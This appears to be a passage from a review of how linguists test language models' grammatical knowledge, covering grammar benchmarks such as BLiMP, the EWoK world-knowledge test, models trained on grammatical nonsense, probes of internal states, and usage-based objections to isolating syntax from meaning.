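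Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that lack of data was the main obstacle in all eight paradigms. It is less clear what the models learned from the additional text, because that text followed the same sentence patterns as the test. A model could do better on the pairs about Mark by learning that a name often follows "himself that", without learning what "himself" can refer to. The researchers report that training on one paradigm often improved results on related ones, which suggests broader learning, but it also worsened results on some others. Testing the trained models on the same rule in a different sentence pattern would show whether they had learned the rule or only the original pattern.

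A language model can sometimes learn about a construction that is rare in its training text. In 2024 Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed every instance of one such construction from a model's training text, and the model still learned something about it from related constructions.

### Testing people and models under equal conditions

Odd content makes people less accurate too. On the Italian nonce sentences described earlier, people's accuracy fell about as much as the network's. The effect of content also depends on experience with language. In a 2010 study by Ewa Dąbrowska, the particular words in a sentence affected laypeople's judgments of long-distance questions more than linguists'. A model's drop in accuracy on strange sentences must therefore be larger than people's to suggest that the model differs from them.

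Comparing people with models requires giving both the same chance to understand the task. Millière describes a study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues that did not do this. It tested agreement in nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ...". The researchers gave people instructions, examples and feedback before the test, but gave the models only the test sentences. GPT-2 XL handled short nested clauses almost perfectly but fell below chance when a phrase such as "near the cabinet" made them longer. The researchers concluded that such models are fundamentally limited in processing nested structure over a distance.

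In 2023 Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with Chinchilla, a larger model, and put several example sentences before each item. Chinchilla did better than people even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures, despite their training. In the original comparison, therefore, only the people had practised.

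The new result removes the evidence for a fundamental limit, but it doesn't show that Chinchilla and people process the sentences the same way. Examples that explain a task can also reveal a shortcut. If the last verb in every example agreed with the first noun, a model could copy that pattern without analysing the clauses. The examples given to people or models should therefore vary as much as the test items do.

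Smaller differences in procedure matter too. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) points out that in the experiment by Dentella and colleagues, people pressed one of two keys, while the models wrote open answers that the researchers then coded. When the comparison used matched pairs instead, people were more likely to accept a sentence if its surprisal was lower than its partner's. The difference in surprisal correlated with human judgments at −0.74 and −0.67 for the two GPT-3 models.

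### A test of world knowledge built the same way

If a test isolates linguistic competence, a model with no world knowledge should be able to pass it. Checking this requires a separate test of world knowledge. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) provides one. It was built with the same tools as the grammar sets, but it keeps every sentence grammatical and varies plausibility across conditions instead.

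Each item combines two contexts with two target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who then turns left or right:

| Target | After "Ali turns left" | After "Ali turns right" |
|---|---|---|
| The piano is right of Ali. | plausible | implausible |
| The piano is left of Ali. | implausible | plausible |

If C₁ and C₂ are the contexts and T₁ and T₂ the targets, the model has to satisfy both

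P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

Each comparison uses the same target after different contexts, so the score doesn't depend on whether "left" or "right" is more common. The model gets half a point for each correct comparison. If it gives both targets a higher probability after the same context in every item, it scores 50%.

The set has 4,374 items on 11 subjects, from social relations to the properties of materials. A program generated them from 880 templates with five sets of names and objects. People averaged 95%, while the best of 20 open models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 80%. Replacing only the names and objects, which should make no difference, changed the accuracy of two small models by 7 points.

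People sometimes get these items wrong. Many accepted, for example, that a bakery north of someone is south of them once they turn around. Ivanova and colleagues therefore use human ratings to examine the items rather than to replace the labels.

### Models trained on grammatical nonsense

In *Learning syntax without semantics*, Winston and Kolter (2026) then tried to produce a model with grammar but no world knowledge. They replaced the content words of a training text but kept its grammatical structure, much as Gulordava and colleagues had done with test sentences. They trained small models on the resulting nonsense and compared them with models trained on the original text.

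The models trained on nonsense did about as well as the ordinary ones on BLiMP and SyntaxGym, but scored at chance on EWoK. This is good evidence that a model can learn the patterns in those grammar tests without learning what usually happens in the world. It also supports the grammar tests, since average scores on them apparently do not depend much on world knowledge.

The chance score on EWoK is harder to interpret on its own. *GPT-BERT (SAMBAL)* (2026), the model card, describes models trained on only 10 million words. A model trained on so little text may know little about the world even if the text makes sense, so its score has to be compared with the ordinary version's. Even models with billions of parameters averaged only 62% on spatial relations in Ivanova and colleagues' tests.

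In another experiment, models trained on nonsense preferred the grammatical sentence when grammar and plausibility conflicted, while ordinarily trained models preferred the plausible one. Both did about equally well on standard grammar tests. A small model that fails on these conflicting items may therefore have learned the rule but given plausibility more weight.

None of this shows that ordinary models separate grammar from world knowledge. Training on nonsense removes the word associations that normally help with prediction, so a model has more to gain from learning grammar. This may be why a nonsense-trained model with 5 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 30 million when training text was limited.

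The results may not carry over to large models either. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), a study of how models learn languages with disrupted syntax or meaning, found that small models such as GPT-2 depend more on grammatical structure. Models with billions of parameters were less sensitive to disrupted syntax and better at using meaning.

### Reading grammaticality from internal states

For ordinary models, researchers can look for the distinction inside the network. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on the internal states of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probe learned to distinguish 50,000 newspaper and book sentences from copies damaged by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. The researchers then tested it on BLiMP and other sets, which contain subtler errors that were not in its training data.

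With Gemma 2 at 9 billion parameters, the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher in 88% of BLiMP pairs, compared with 75% for average log-probability per token. The probe's advantage was greater when the sentences were not paired. A randomly drawn grammatical sentence outscored a randomly drawn ungrammatical one 79% of the time with the probe, but only 58% with log-probability. Log-probability did better than the probe on pairs that differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle".

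These two results together are the main evidence that the probe detects something other than likelihood. A probe that only measured probability more precisely should have done better on plausibility too. The probe's scores also correlated only weakly with log-probability on BLiMP (0.23 to 0.31).

The probe does not win everywhere. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 on BLiMP pairs:

| Area of grammar | Log-probability (%) | Probe (%) |
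|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 62 | 84 |
| Argument structure | 65 | 85 |
| Islands | 65 | 78 |
| Words like "themselves" | 99 | 98 |
| Ellipsis | 82 | 74 |

Log-probability also did better than the probe on Dutch pairs in all four models tested, although the probe, trained only on English, was ahead on most other foreign-language sets. The choice of score may exaggerate the probe's lead on English pairs. Wang and colleagues report about 78% by log-probability and 84–85% by the probe for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but Renduchintala and Bhatia report 83.4% by sentence probability for the closely related Llama 3 model of the same size. The probe's lead on unpaired sentences is probably too large for such details to explain.

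Li and Kim reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler probe, which leaves less room for the probe to learn the distinction by itself. They averaged the internal states for grammatical sentences (μ₁) and for ungrammatical ones (μ₀) and took the difference:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if θ · *x* > 0, where *x* is the sentence's internal state measured from the overall average; that is, if *x* falls on one side of a flat boundary. A control applied the same method to the token just before the error, where both versions are still grammatical. There the probe stayed within 3 points of one trained on shuffled labels.

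Both studies are evidence that models' internal states contain information about grammaticality that is partly separate from plausibility, but neither shows that models use this information when they predict words. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed particular grammatical information from a model's internal states and found that a probe's success at detecting it did not always mean that the model relied on it. Showing that a model uses the information requires an experiment like theirs, which changes the internal states and measures the effect on the model's predictions.

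### The usage-based objection

The tests are based on the assumption that grammar is separate enough from meaning to be worth isolating. Bailly and Gábor trace this assumption to Chomsky's principle of the autonomy of syntax. Usage-based linguists reject that principle and hold that people learn grammar, word meanings and typical situations from the same experiences and use them together.

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, apply this view to language models. They describe a language as a network of constructions, which are learned pairings of form and function that range from single words to abstract sentence patterns. One example is "X is the new Y", as in "50 is the new 40". People readily use the pattern to form new sentences, such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil". But "Orange is the new oil" makes little sense, although it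 has the same grammatical form. Speakers' knowledge of what can go in each slot involves meaning and culture.

Rules that refer only to grammatical categories also allow too many sentences. They permit "Explain him the problem" and "The tall winds hit the afraid boy", which speakers avoid because English has more conventional ways to say the same thing. On this view, sensitivity to frequency, context and plausibility is part of knowing a language, so a test that removes these cues measures only part of competence. A model that does worse on nonsense sentences may be behaving as a speaker would.

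Lupyan adds that children use language skilfully long before they can judge that a meaningless sentence is grammatical, so competent use cannot depend on that ability. This is a strong argument against demanding explicit judgments from a model. It is a weaker argument against probability comparisons, which require no judgment, or against Berko's wug test, which children can do.

Evidence from children also supports a degree of independence between grammar and vocabulary. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues describe recordings of six English-speaking children between the ages of one and three. On average, two of the children shared fewer than 20% of their first 100 words and only about 40% of their first 1,000, yet their grammars were already very similar. If grammar depended closely on the particular words a child knows, we would expect their grammars to differ more. The similarity doesn't show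 that grammar is independent of meaning in general, because the children may have had similar experiences but learned different words for them.

The study of nonsense-trained models weakens the strongest usage-based claim, that learning grammar requires meaning, at least for the contrasts in BLiMP and SyntaxGym. Its result doesn't extend to constructions such as "X is the new Y", which those tests leave out. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) examined one such type of construction, which includes "not to mention". Models learned its form far earlier in training than its meaning, and models trained on about as much text as a person encounters didn't learn the meaning at all. A model can thus learn a construction's form before its meaning, even if it uses the two together once fully trained.

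Weissweiler and colleagues accept that some constructions behave almost like rules. Their objection therefore matters less for agreement, since "The spoons in the decade often vote" has the correct verb form even though it makes little sense. It matters more for patterns such as "sold her sister the document", where the choice of verb depends partly on meaning and frequency. For natural-language tests in general, they recommend taking sentences from real text, having people rate them for naturalness and plausibility, and varying the context systematically.
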